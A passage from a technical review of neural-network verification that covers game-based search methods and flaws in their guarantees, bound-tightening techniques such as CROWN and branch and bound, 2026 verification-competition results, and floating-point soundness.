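where n counts the visits to the parent and n_j the visits to that branch. Suppose the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with 15 visits and an average reward of 0.2 scores 0.83, while one with 5 visits and an average of 0.1 scores 1.19. The program tries the second branch next, because it knows less about it. After a set time it commits to the best first move and continues from there.

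This procedure would find the nearest failure on the grid if it explored the whole tree. Since it cannot, Wicker and colleagues stop it when the best result has not improved for 1/ε rounds, or 10 rounds for ε = 0.1. They call this "1/ε-convergence", but ε only determines how long the search continues without improvement, whereas in DeepGO it limited the error in the answer.

A search stopped early gives only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, because a closer failure may exist on a branch the program never explored.

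### When a complete search would be a proof

The paper's Theorem 2 covers only grid images. If player II cooperates and the players reach the best possible result, no misclassified grid image is closer to the original than the one they find, because they can reach any grid image through some sequence of moves.

The example network shows how a Lipschitz constant covers the remaining inputs. Place grid points 0.2 apart on the square of inputs, 11 along each side and 121 in all. The largest value of y at these points is 2. Every other input is within 0.1 of some grid point in each coordinate, so the two changes add up to at most 0.2. If we measure distance by this sum (the L1 distance), the network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so

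y ≤ 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4,

which proves that y stays below 2.5. DeepGO's nested search took 143 runs to answer the same question, although with a looser constant of 2.5.

The number of grid points needed depends on how we measure distance. If we measure by the largest change to any one input, the constant is still 2, but every point is within 0.1 of a grid point. The bound drops to 2.2, and a coarser grid of 36 points, spaced 0.4 apart, is enough to prove y ≤ 2.4.

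With n inputs, a spacing of 0.2 requires 11^n evaluations, which is about 26 billion for ten inputs and 10^816 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Under the L1 distance, the spacing would also have to shrink as n grows, because the small changes to each input add up. A fixed grid is also wasteful because it has as many points where y is near 0 as where y is near 2. DeepGO's saw-tooth bound lets it skip areas that cannot contain the extreme.

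Wicker and colleagues state the argument for classifiers in Theorem 3. They call a grid image a "misclassification aggregator" for a radius β if a correct label there guarantees a correct label everywhere within β. If every grid image has this property for τ/2, and the complete search finds no failure within distance d, then no adversarial example exists within d.

Theorem 4 gives a spacing that is supposed to ensure this property. Let ħ be a Lipschitz constant for the network's confidences under the L1 distance. For any two inputs in different classes, the confidence in the first input's class differs between them by some amount. Let ℓ be the smallest such amount over all pairs. Two inputs in different classes must then be more than ℓ/ħ apart, because that confidence differs by at least ℓ. If τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, the class cannot change within τ/2 of a grid image.

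### Two conditions that fail

The definitions lead to two problems that the paper does not discuss. First, L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid points do not cover the input region when it has two or more dimensions. The appendix claims that they do, and says only that this follows from the definitions. In two dimensions each ball is a diamond, and the diamonds cover only half of the plane. For example, with τ = 0.2 the diamonds have a radius of 0.1, but the point (0.1, 0.1) is at an L1 distance of 0.2 from the nearest grid points. In n dimensions the balls cover 1/n! of the space, which is less than one part in three million for ten inputs.

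A network that misclassified only a small patch around (0.1, 0.1) would therefore meet the conditions of Theorem 3 and still have an adversarial example. Under the largest-change distance, the balls are squares of side τ, which do fill the plane. Wicker and colleagues say other distances are allowed if the balls cover the region, but their proof and Theorem 4 both use L1.

The second problem is that ℓ is zero for any network whose confidences vary continuously and that assigns images to more than one class. Suppose one image gradually turns into another that the network assigns to a different class. At some point the label changes, and the network's confidences are almost equal for images just before and just after that point. We can make the difference as small as we like by choosing images closer together. Theorem 4 then requires τ ≤ 0, which no grid can satisfy.

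Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images. The estimate would usually be positive, because few of those images are close to a class boundary, but it would be larger than the true minimum and so could not justify any grid spacing. They also suggest computing ℓ by reachability analysis, as in DeepGO, but the correct result would approach zero.

One way to avoid the problem is to leave no inputs between the grid points. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) adds a step that rounds each input to one of finitely many values before the network processes it. Running the network on every rounded input is then a complete proof and needs no Lipschitz constant. This takes at most one run per rounded input, so it is manageable only when the network has few input dimensions.

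### How DeepGame restates the conditions

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, extend the method in a program, DeepGame, and change both conditions. They replace τ/2 with the distance from a grid point to the centre of a grid cell. For n inputs, this distance is nτ/2 under the L1 distance, √n·τ/2 under the Euclidean distance and τ/2 under the largest-change distance. For an MNIST image with τ = 0.1, these distances are 39.2, 1.4 and 0.05.

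Balls of this size cover every cell whose corners are all in the grid, but they can leave gaps at the edge of the region. If the allowed change is 0.35 and τ is 0.2, the outermost grid point within the region is at 0.2 and covers values only up to 0.3. Extending the grid slightly past the edge closes these gaps.

Wu and colleagues also replace ℓ with a separate margin for each grid image, equal to the confidence in its top class minus the confidence in the runner-up. The class cannot change within a distance of

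margin / (sum of the two classes' Lipschitz constants),

where the sum is the largest one over all rival classes. With a margin of 0.6 and constants of 2 and 2, that distance is 0.15. If it is at least the covering radius for every grid image, the paper concludes that the nearest failure on the grid is at most one covering radius further away than the true nearest failure.

This can prove that a safe region is safe, but it follows from the definitions that the error bound does not apply when the region contains a failure. If the condition holds at every grid point, each ball contains only one class. Neighbouring balls overlap or touch, so the whole region must belong to one class, apart from exact ties. If a class boundary crosses the region, some grid image near it has too small a margin to meet the condition, and refining the grid only places new points closer to the boundary.

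The condition is still useful if we apply it only within a smaller radius r. If r is below the maximum safe radius, the margin stays positive throughout that region, again apart from exact ties, so checking a fine enough grid can prove the region safe. The grid must be finer as r approaches the maximum safe radius. The distance to a known failure gives the upper bound.

The margin formula also gives a safe radius from a single run of the network on the original image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for such bounds, calls this certification and distinguishes it from verification, which requires a separate algorithm to check the network. A grid search can prove a larger radius, but it needs many more runs.

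### How well the search finds failures

In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues set each changed pixel to its lowest or highest possible value instead of moving it by a small τ. The results therefore show how well the method works as an attack, and would not support a proof even if Theorem 4 were correct.

Wicker and colleagues compared the game with two attacks that use the network's weights. The Carlini–Wagner attack treats the search for a small change as an optimisation problem, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses derivatives to rank the pixels. They limited the game to one minute per image on 1,000 random images from each dataset, and took the figures for the other attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper. Wu and colleagues later retested all three alongside DeepGame on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, counting only images the network originally classified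 correctly. The table shows the average number of changes.

| Attack | MNIST, first test | CIFAR-10, first test | MNIST, retest | CIFAR-10, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-guided game | 14.1 | 9 | 27.96 | 9.19 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| JSMA | 17 and 20 | 25 and 20 | 33.86 | 19.61 |
| DeepGame | – | – | 6.11 | 2.86 |

The first test has two figures for JSMA because it included two versions. In the CIFAR-10 column, the Carlini–Wagner figure counts pixels, while the others count individual colour values, of which each pixel has three. Wicker and colleagues note that the Carlini–Wagner figure could be anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 colour values, so the column does not show which attack was better.

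The retest counts pixels for every tool, and in it the Carlini–Wagner attack clearly beats the original game. The game's MNIST average is almost twice its earlier value. The two tests used different networks, images and settings, so the cause of the increase is unclear, but upper bounds from a search stopped early evidently depend heavily on how the search is set up. DeepGame's good results also came from an attack, because for this comparison Wu and colleagues used steps of size 1 and a search rule that does not guarantee finding the nearest failure.

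The original game worked best where failures were easy to find. Wicker and colleagues tested the winning network from the Nexar challenge, a competition to classify traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. Each image has 37,632 colour values, and changing an average of 4.85 of them changed the label. The search took 0.303 seconds per image. In a second test, the search used 500 images that the network did not classify as green and made it classify all of them as green, with an average of 3.23 changes.

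On two MNIST images, the search found two-pixel changes within 50 rounds, and Wicker and colleagues report confirming that these were optimal. On the ImageNet classifier VGG16, 113 changes to an image of a great white shark switched its label to another shark species. The best result stopped improving within 20 rounds, but so much of the tree was unexplored that this does not show that 113 is close to the minimum.

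Wicker and colleagues also printed an altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO, an object-detection network, still misclassified it. They argue that this answers an earlier claim that camera movement makes adversarial examples harmless. The result is a counterexample if that claim is meant to be general, but one altered photograph cannot show how often altered images are still misclassified after being printed and photographed again.

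The paper concludes that "we have not yet found a network that is safe". This is expected from an attack that usually succeeds, and it means no experiment tested whether the method can prove safety.

### Lower bounds from DeepGame

Wu and colleagues keep Monte Carlo tree search for upper bounds and add separate searches for lower bounds. For the maximum safe radius, they use A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A* adds each altered image's distance from the original to an estimate of how much further the nearest failure is, then explores the image with the lowest total.

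The second part of the estimate comes from the margin formula. Suppose one image is at distance 0.2 with a margin of 0.6, another is at distance 0.3 with a margin of 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants add up to 4. The totals are 0.2 + 0.6/4 = 0.35 and 0.3 + 0.1/4 = 0.325, so A* explores the second image first. The second part is "admissible", meaning it never exceeds the true remaining distance, so A* does not pass over a closer failure. This guarantee requires a proved Lipschitz constant, since a constant that is too small would make the second part too large.

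DeepGame raises the lower bound whenever it has explored every image reachable in a given number of steps. Wu and colleagues assume that all images at the same depth of the tree are equally far from the original. This is false for the Euclidean distance, where two steps on one pixel give a distance of 2τ but one step on each of two pixels gives only 1.41τ. A valid lower bound has to use the smallest distance from the original to any unexplored image.

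DeepGame also bounds a second quantity, feature robustness. The program divides the image into separate features, and player I now chooses which feature player II must alter, trying to make failure as hard as possible. In one illustration, an attacker needs two changes if any pixel can be altered, but one restricted to a single feature needs three in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. Player I would choose the grass, so the feature robustness is five.

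The program computes the lower bound for this game with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. If it has already found for player I that the grass needs five changes, and it then finds a failure in the sky after three, it can ignore all other changes to the sky. The bound gives no guarantee against an attacker who can change pixels across several features.

For one MNIST image of a four, the Euclidean bounds on the maximum safe radius were 0.012 and 2.84. The lower bound is equivalent to changing one pixel by about three of its 255 grey levels. The upper bound is more than 200 times as large, equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound applies only to grid images unless the margin condition holds, and the paper doesn't give the grid spacing or the Lipschitz constants behind it.

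The upper and lower bounds on feature robustness came closer together. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship with ten features, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.75 in three rounds, and the lower bound reached 0.48, although the paper gives 0.56 elsewhere. For a picture of a speed-limit sign, the search found no failure within the allowed distance for at least one feature, so there was no upper bound.

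The number of pixels explains much of the remaining gap. Changing a single pixel of an MNIST image by one step up or down gives 1,568 altered images, and two steps give about 1.2 million more, so A* mostly examines very small changes. Its rounds took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown. When Wu and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and increased the number of features that could change from two to ten, the bounds moved further apart. The bounds would eventually meet on the grid, but not in any practical time for a full image, because Wu and colleagues also prove that the time to solve the game grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

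### Related searches

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska 2019) applies the game to video classifiers. Player I chooses an optical flow, which records how pixels move between two consecutive frames, and player II alters it. The method computes the upper bounds with a gradient-based search instead of Monte Carlo tree search, and the lower bounds with A*, as before. It keeps DeepGame's covering radius and error bound. The safe radius measures changes to the motion rather than to the pixels, so it does not rule out an attack that alters the frames directly.

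Monte Carlo tree search can also guide a proof that needs no Lipschitz constant. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines it with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. Each node of the tree represents all inputs for which certain ReLU neurons are active or inactive, and an over-approximation bounds the network's output on that set. The search favours nodes that are deep in the tree or have especially bad bounds, since these are more likely to contain a real failure. The property holds for the entire input region if the method proves it in every case.

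On 552 problems, this program was up to 15.2 times as fast as existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 24.7 times as fast on CIFAR-10. It can resolve infinitely many inputs at one node, whereas checking a grid point covers only the inputs close to it. Its running time still depends on how tightly the over-approximation bounds each case.

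## Whether tighter relaxations and case splitting remove the looseness

A verifier whose bound is too loose can relax the network more precisely, or split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. Either approach can prove that the example network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) stays below 2.5, which the triangle relaxation could not do. Both need more computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Researchers disagree about how often the worst case occurs in practice. Better algorithms can remove the looseness if it is rare, but if it is common, a tighter bound only replaces looseness with a longer running time.

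### Bounding backwards from the output

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods that appeared within a few months of each other, supply the quick bounds in many current verifiers. Like Fast-Lin, they start at the output and replace neurons with lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Suppose the quantity to bound from above is

c1·a1 + … + cn·an + d,

where a1 to an are the outputs of the ReLU neurons in one layer. An unstable neuron has an input zi between li < 0 and ui > 0. If its coefficient ci is positive, the method substitutes the upper side of the triangle, as Fast-Lin does. If ci is negative, it substitutes a lower line

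ai ≥ αi·zi, with αi between 0 and 1.

The result is linear in the zi. Each zi is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, so the expression is also linear in those outputs, and the same step applies again. For a lower bound, the two lines are swapped.

Fast-Lin gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* introduced DeepPoly, which chooses between slopes of 0 and 1. The area between the two lines is ui(ui − li)/2 with slope 0 and −li(ui − li)/2 with slope 1. DeepPoly picks the slope that gives the smaller area, so it uses slope 0 when ui ≤ −li. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, but the number of constraints could then multiply with every layer of substitution.

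The paper illustrates DeepPoly on a network that begins with the example network. Both neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], where the two areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses slope 0. This gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, the same as the triangle relaxation. A further layer then computes

p = y + ReLU(a1 − a2) + 1 and q = ReLU(a1 − a2),

and the task is to prove that p always exceeds q. Adding the separate upper bounds gives p ≤ 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Substituting back to the inputs gives p ≤ x1 + x2/2 + 4 ≤ 5.5, while the true maximum is 5. The intervals for p and q are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap and so prove nothing. But p − q = y + 1, which is at least 1, so bounding the difference completes the proof.

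The best slope is sometimes between 0 and 1. For example, the function ReLU(x) − x/2 has a minimum of 0 for x in [−2, 2]. Replacing ReLU(x) with the lower line αx gives (α − 1/2)x, whose minimum is −1 for a slope of 0 or 1, but 0 for a slope of 1/2. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a program can adjust the slopes to improve the bound and stop at any time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α-CROWN, which does this by gradient ascent for the bounds on hidden neurons as well as the final one.

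### Relaxing several neurons together

No choice of slopes can lower the example network's bound below 3, because CROWN and DeepPoly relax each neuron separately. A joint relaxation can. The inputs of the two neurons fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, and on that diamond every real pair of outputs satisfies

a1 + a2 ≤ 2.

Adding this inequality to the linear program gives y ≤ 2, which is exact.

To find such inequalities in general, a verifier has to account for up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons in a group of k. It also has to choose the groups. A layer of 1,024 neurons contains 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Verifiers of this kind, such as PRIMA, therefore select small groups and approximate the joint shape for each.

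Even a perfect joint relaxation of every layer can leave a gap in a deeper network. Take one input x in [−1, 1], a first layer with a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(−x), and the output

a1 − ReLU(a1 − a2).

Since a1 − a2 = x, the output is always 0. The first layer produces (a1, a2) = (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Any convex relaxation that contains these two points must also contain the point halfway between them, where x = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1/2. At that point, the last ReLU gives 0, so the computed output is 1/2. The best layer-by-layer relaxation therefore has an upper bound of 1/2, which is no better than the bound from the triangle relaxations.

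This problem does not arise with only one hidden layer, because a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. In the deeper network, the verifier could get the exact answer either by relaxing both layers together or by splitting the problem at x = 0. As before, relaxing more layers together means more combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Non-convex shapes can avoid the gap, but they are harder to compute with. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) discusses zonotopes with added linear constraints and error terms that can take only two values. These shapes can describe softmax, a function in transformers that ordinary zonotopes enclose poorly. Existing methods compute bounds from them with a mixed-integer solver, whose running time can grow exponentially. Winninger and colleagues propose using Lagrangian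 duality instead.

### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound starts with a quick bound on the whole problem. If this is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the inputs into those that make it active and those that make it inactive. In each case that neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, drops any it proves, and splits the rest again.

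To prove that y stays below 2.5, it would proceed as follows on the example network.

| Case | Upper bound as a function of the inputs | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| First neuron inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| First neuron active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| Both neurons active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| First active, second inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Splitting the first neuron settles the inactive case, but the bound on the active case is still 3, because at x1 = x2 = 1 the second neuron's input is 0 and its triangle still allows an output of 1. The overall bound is the larger of the two cases' bounds, so the first split does not improve it. Splitting the second neuron within the active case lowers every bound to 2 and completes the proof. The search ends with three cases, whereas the exact calculation by hand needed four.

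Each split replaces one case with two, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. For example, if the outputs of k copies of the example network, each with its own inputs, are added together, the true maximum is 2k and the bound without splitting is 3k. To prove that the sum stays below 2k + 0.5, the verifier needs a tight bound on every copy at once. Splitting each copy into three cases, as in the table, gives 3^k cases in total. That is 59,049 cases for 10 copies, which have 20 neurons, and about 3.5 billion for 20 copies.

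The joint inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2, applied to each copy, proves the same property without splitting, so a better relaxation can remove the need for an exponential search. It cannot do so for every network unless P = NP, because exact verification is NP-complete.

Verifiers can also split the input region, which suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks.

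### Quick bounds inside the search

A search with thousands of cases needs a fast bound for each one. Tests by Weng and colleagues suggest that linear programming is usually too slow for this. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, instead uses a graphics processor (GPU) to run the backward calculation on many cases in parallel.

The backward calculation also has to use the conditions that define each case. The method β-CROWN adds them to the bound with multipliers. In a case where z ≤ 0, the quantity −βz is never negative if β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. Suppose a later layer needs an upper bound on x1 in the case where both neurons of the example network are inactive. The input box alone gives x1 ≤ 1. Adding the two conditions with multipliers of 1/2 gives

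x1 ≤ x1 − (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = 0,

which is exact. The program adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps together with the slopes, and no solver is necessary.

α,β-CROWN can also tighten its bounds with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real solution satisfies. The inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2 is one example. The search can also generate them. Let t1 and t2 be switches that equal 1 when their neurons are active and 0 otherwise. If the verifier has proved that no violation occurs with both neurons active, it can add

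t1 + t2 ≤ 1

to the remaining search for a violation. Other cases then need not examine that combination again. NeuralSAT, another verifier, records failed combinations as logical clauses, a technique it takes from programs that solve problems such as 3-SAT.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses α-CROWN's bounds to set up a mixed-integer program. In both designs, the verifier can discard cases sooner when the bounds are tighter and examine more cases in the same time when the bounds are faster to compute.

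### Using attacks and samples to tighten bounds

Splitting a false property into ever smaller cases wastes time. Charon, the verifier that Anderson and colleagues compared with AI2, therefore splits a case only when its attack finds no counterexample and its bound does not prove the property for that case. Most tools in the 2026 competition also search for counterexamples before or while trying to prove a property.

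Samples can also help to choose the relaxation itself. A verifier computes an interval for a neuron's input that is wider than the true range, and a line that fits the activation function closely on that interval may fit poorly on the part that real inputs reach. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents DualApp, a tool that also estimates an interval inside the true range, either by running random inputs from the region or by moving the input along the neuron's gradient. DualApp picks a line that is tight on this inner interval and keeps it if it is valid on the wider one. Otherwise, it uses an ordinary line for the wider interval.

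For example, suppose a neuron applies the sigmoid function, its computed input interval is [0, 4], and samples reach only [0, 2]. The tangent at 1 lies above the sigmoid on all of [0, 4], so DualApp could use it as the upper line. Its average gap from the curve over [0, 2] is about a quarter of the gap for the tangent at 2, the midpoint of the wider interval. For the lower line, DualApp might use the straight line between the curve's values at 0 and 2. That line reaches 1.26 at 4, where the sigmoid is only 0.98, so it fails the check.

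Bad samples can make the bound looser but not unsound, because every line has to be valid on the wider interval. This is a safer use of sampling than DeepGO's estimate of the Lipschitz constant, where an unlucky set of points can produce a false bound.

Xue and colleagues report that DualApp raises the share of images proved robust by 100 to 1,000 per cent. The certified radius rises by much less, 10.64 per cent on average and 66.53 per cent at most. Both results can hold because a small increase in radius can bring many images past a fixed threshold, and a percentage gain looks large when the starting share is low. They tested only sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks. DualApp's approach could not improve the upper line for an unstable ReLU, because any valid line must lie on or above the function at both ends of the wider interval, and the triangle's upper side is already the lowest line that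 does so.

### What verifiers solved in the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, which Ladner and colleagues ran on 3,373 problems in 24 groups, with a total time budget of 132 hours. Each problem specifies a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing.

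α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, which suggests that others can now reproduce the main techniques quickly.

The overall share depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the problems came from safeNLP, a group of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Results on some other groups were very different.

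| Problems | Parameters per network | Number | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
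| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count alone doesn't predict which problems are hard. α,β-CROWN did worse on the small transformers than on a network almost 2,000 times as large. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, although some of them may have been false.

The competition also gives a rough measure of what case splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen, a colleague of the organisers, wrote a baseline entry called SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without any case splitting.

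| Problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| MNIST digits under learned distortions | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| Relusplitter | 28 | 96 |

SuperSimple's quick bound was almost always tight enough on the malware classifiers, but on ACAS Xu and safeNLP it failed to prove more than half of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved. The comparison is not fully controlled, because SuperSimple ran on CPUs and α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a GPU. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, partly because the benchmark proposers had deliberately removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

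Relusplitter, the last group in the table, shows that looseness depends on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. Its creators took networks from earlier competitions and made stable neurons unstable without changing the networks' outputs. One way to do this is to replace a neuron that always outputs z, with z in [0, 2], by

ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1.

This always equals z, but both new neurons are unstable. At z = 1, their triangle relaxations allow any value from 0.5 to 1.5. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in the group, which includes both original and altered networks, so case splitting could remove the added looseness within the time limits.

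Scores from different years are hard to compare because participants vote each year on which groups of problems to include. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 8 teams and 16 groups of problems in the main track. In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 24 groups, but it removed the easiest problems from several of them, so its involvement did not simply favour its own tool.

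### The largest networks, and language models

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, classifies photographs with 150,528 colour values. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every value. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, and three other tools proved at least 15. However, Ladner and colleagues do not say how much each value may change, which matters as much as how many values change. The result shows that a verifier can obtain a useful bound on a network of 138 million parameters, but not that VGG-16 is robust to changes of any practical size.

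For the smaller image classifiers whose input regions are stated, each colour value may change by a few of its 255 levels. Larger changes can be verified on networks trained with verification in mind. When every value in a CIFAR-10 image could change by up to 8 levels, α,β-CROWN proved the correct label for 35.49 per cent of test images on one such network. The same network classified 57.19 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

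Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to bound. They multiply variables together and use softmax, so a verifier has to enclose more kinds of nonlinear function. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, and the α,β-CROWN team had shrunk them to make verification possible. Each colour value in an image could change by one level. The team removed the easy properties and those for which an attack had found a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN proved 61.5 per cent of the rest.

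A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this result needs caution. Hardly any of the problems had known counterexamples, so the scoring could not expose a false proof, and the benchmark's creators warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other groups of problems.

The safeNLP problems involve verifying small networks that classify text, not language models. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. One of these networks detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. The input region is the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of rewordings. A proof covers every point in that box, but another rewording could fall outside it.

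*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model with 12 transformer blocks. It tests whether the predicted next token (a word or part of one) stays the same under small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. The method uses zonotopes to bound how fast the outputs can change, then widens the bound by a safety factor. In a test on 50 texts, with changes limited to a radius of 0.002, it classified the prediction as stable for 54 per cent of the texts with a safety factor of 1.5 and 40 per cent with a factor of 2.

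With the larger factor of 2, random sampling and attacks found no false verdict in 150 tests on GPT-2 or 300 on a much smaller model. But these tests don't prove that a factor of 2 is always enough, so the bound is not strictly an over-approximation. The changes also apply to numbers inside the model, so even a strict proof would not directly cover rewordings of the text.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also describes how to propagate zonotopes through language models. It notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to scale to large networks. At that size, a user may be able to compute only a single quick bound, and there is little chance to tighten it by case splitting.

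Memory is another obstacle. A backward calculation that bounds 100,000 neurons at once through another layer of 100,000 needs 10 billion coefficients, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest GPU available in the competition had 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe memory as the practical limit on these methods, because standard implementations keep the network's weights and all the coefficients on one processor. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread the matrices over several processors, which makes larger calculations possible but does not tighten the bounds.

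### A defect that algorithms can remove, or a cost that moves

Progress on ACAS Xu is the best evidence that tighter relaxations and case splitting remove the looseness. In 2017 Reluplex took days over one property and still left four of the 45 networks unsettled. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which include that property on every network, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but the newer tools also have much better bounds to guide the search.

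Verification is NP-complete, but an NP-complete problem can still be manageable at a useful size. One group of problems in the competition encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools solved all 100 problems, although random formulas of this size are not worst cases.

The other reading is based more on the problems that remain unsolved. More than three-quarters of the problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve involved vision transformers or classifiers for CIFAR and TinyImageNet images. These networks are closer than ACAS Xu to the ones people deploy. The verifier also had to cover only a small region for each transformer, because each colour value could change by just one level.

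A larger experiment in the same report measures computation time on six convolutional networks, all trained to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, using about 35 days of computation on them without reaching an answer. The table gives lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, calculated by counting every timeout as a failure or a success, respectively.

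| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
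| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

These figures support the optimistic reading for most images, since α,β-CROWN settled 95 per cent of the problems. For the rest, bounds that were once too loose to prove a property now lead to searches that do not finish. On the first pair of networks, the wider one had more than twice as many timeouts. The unsettled images are a small share of the total, but they are enough to make the possible ranges overlap in all three pairs. Even after 1,000 seconds per image, the results therefore do not show whether the standard or the wide network is more robust.

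## Whether a computed bound holds for the network as it runs

The proofs described so far assume that the network computes with real numbers and that the verifier makes no mistakes. But a computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the network that runs is a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The verifier rounds too, and like any large program it can contain bugs. Separately, DeepGO's estimated Lipschitz constants can make a bound false even in exact arithmetic.

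### A sum that depends on the order of addition

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. In double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, the next number after 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) is 2^53 + 2. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this gap to show that a sum of three terms can have two different results:

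(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

In the first line, the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1, so it rounds to 2^53 and loses the 1. In the second line, every step is exact. In single precision (32 bits), the same rounding happens at 2^24, about 17 million.

A neuron's input is a sum of many weighted terms, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software libraries and how many inputs the machine handles at once. Parallel hardware can also change the order between runs. The same weights may therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or on the same machine at different times. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a label when two classes have almost equal scores.

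### Rounding outwards

A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the first sum, 2^53 + 1 lies between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. Subtracting 2^53 gives the interval [0, 2], which contains both the true value of 1 and the computed value of 0.

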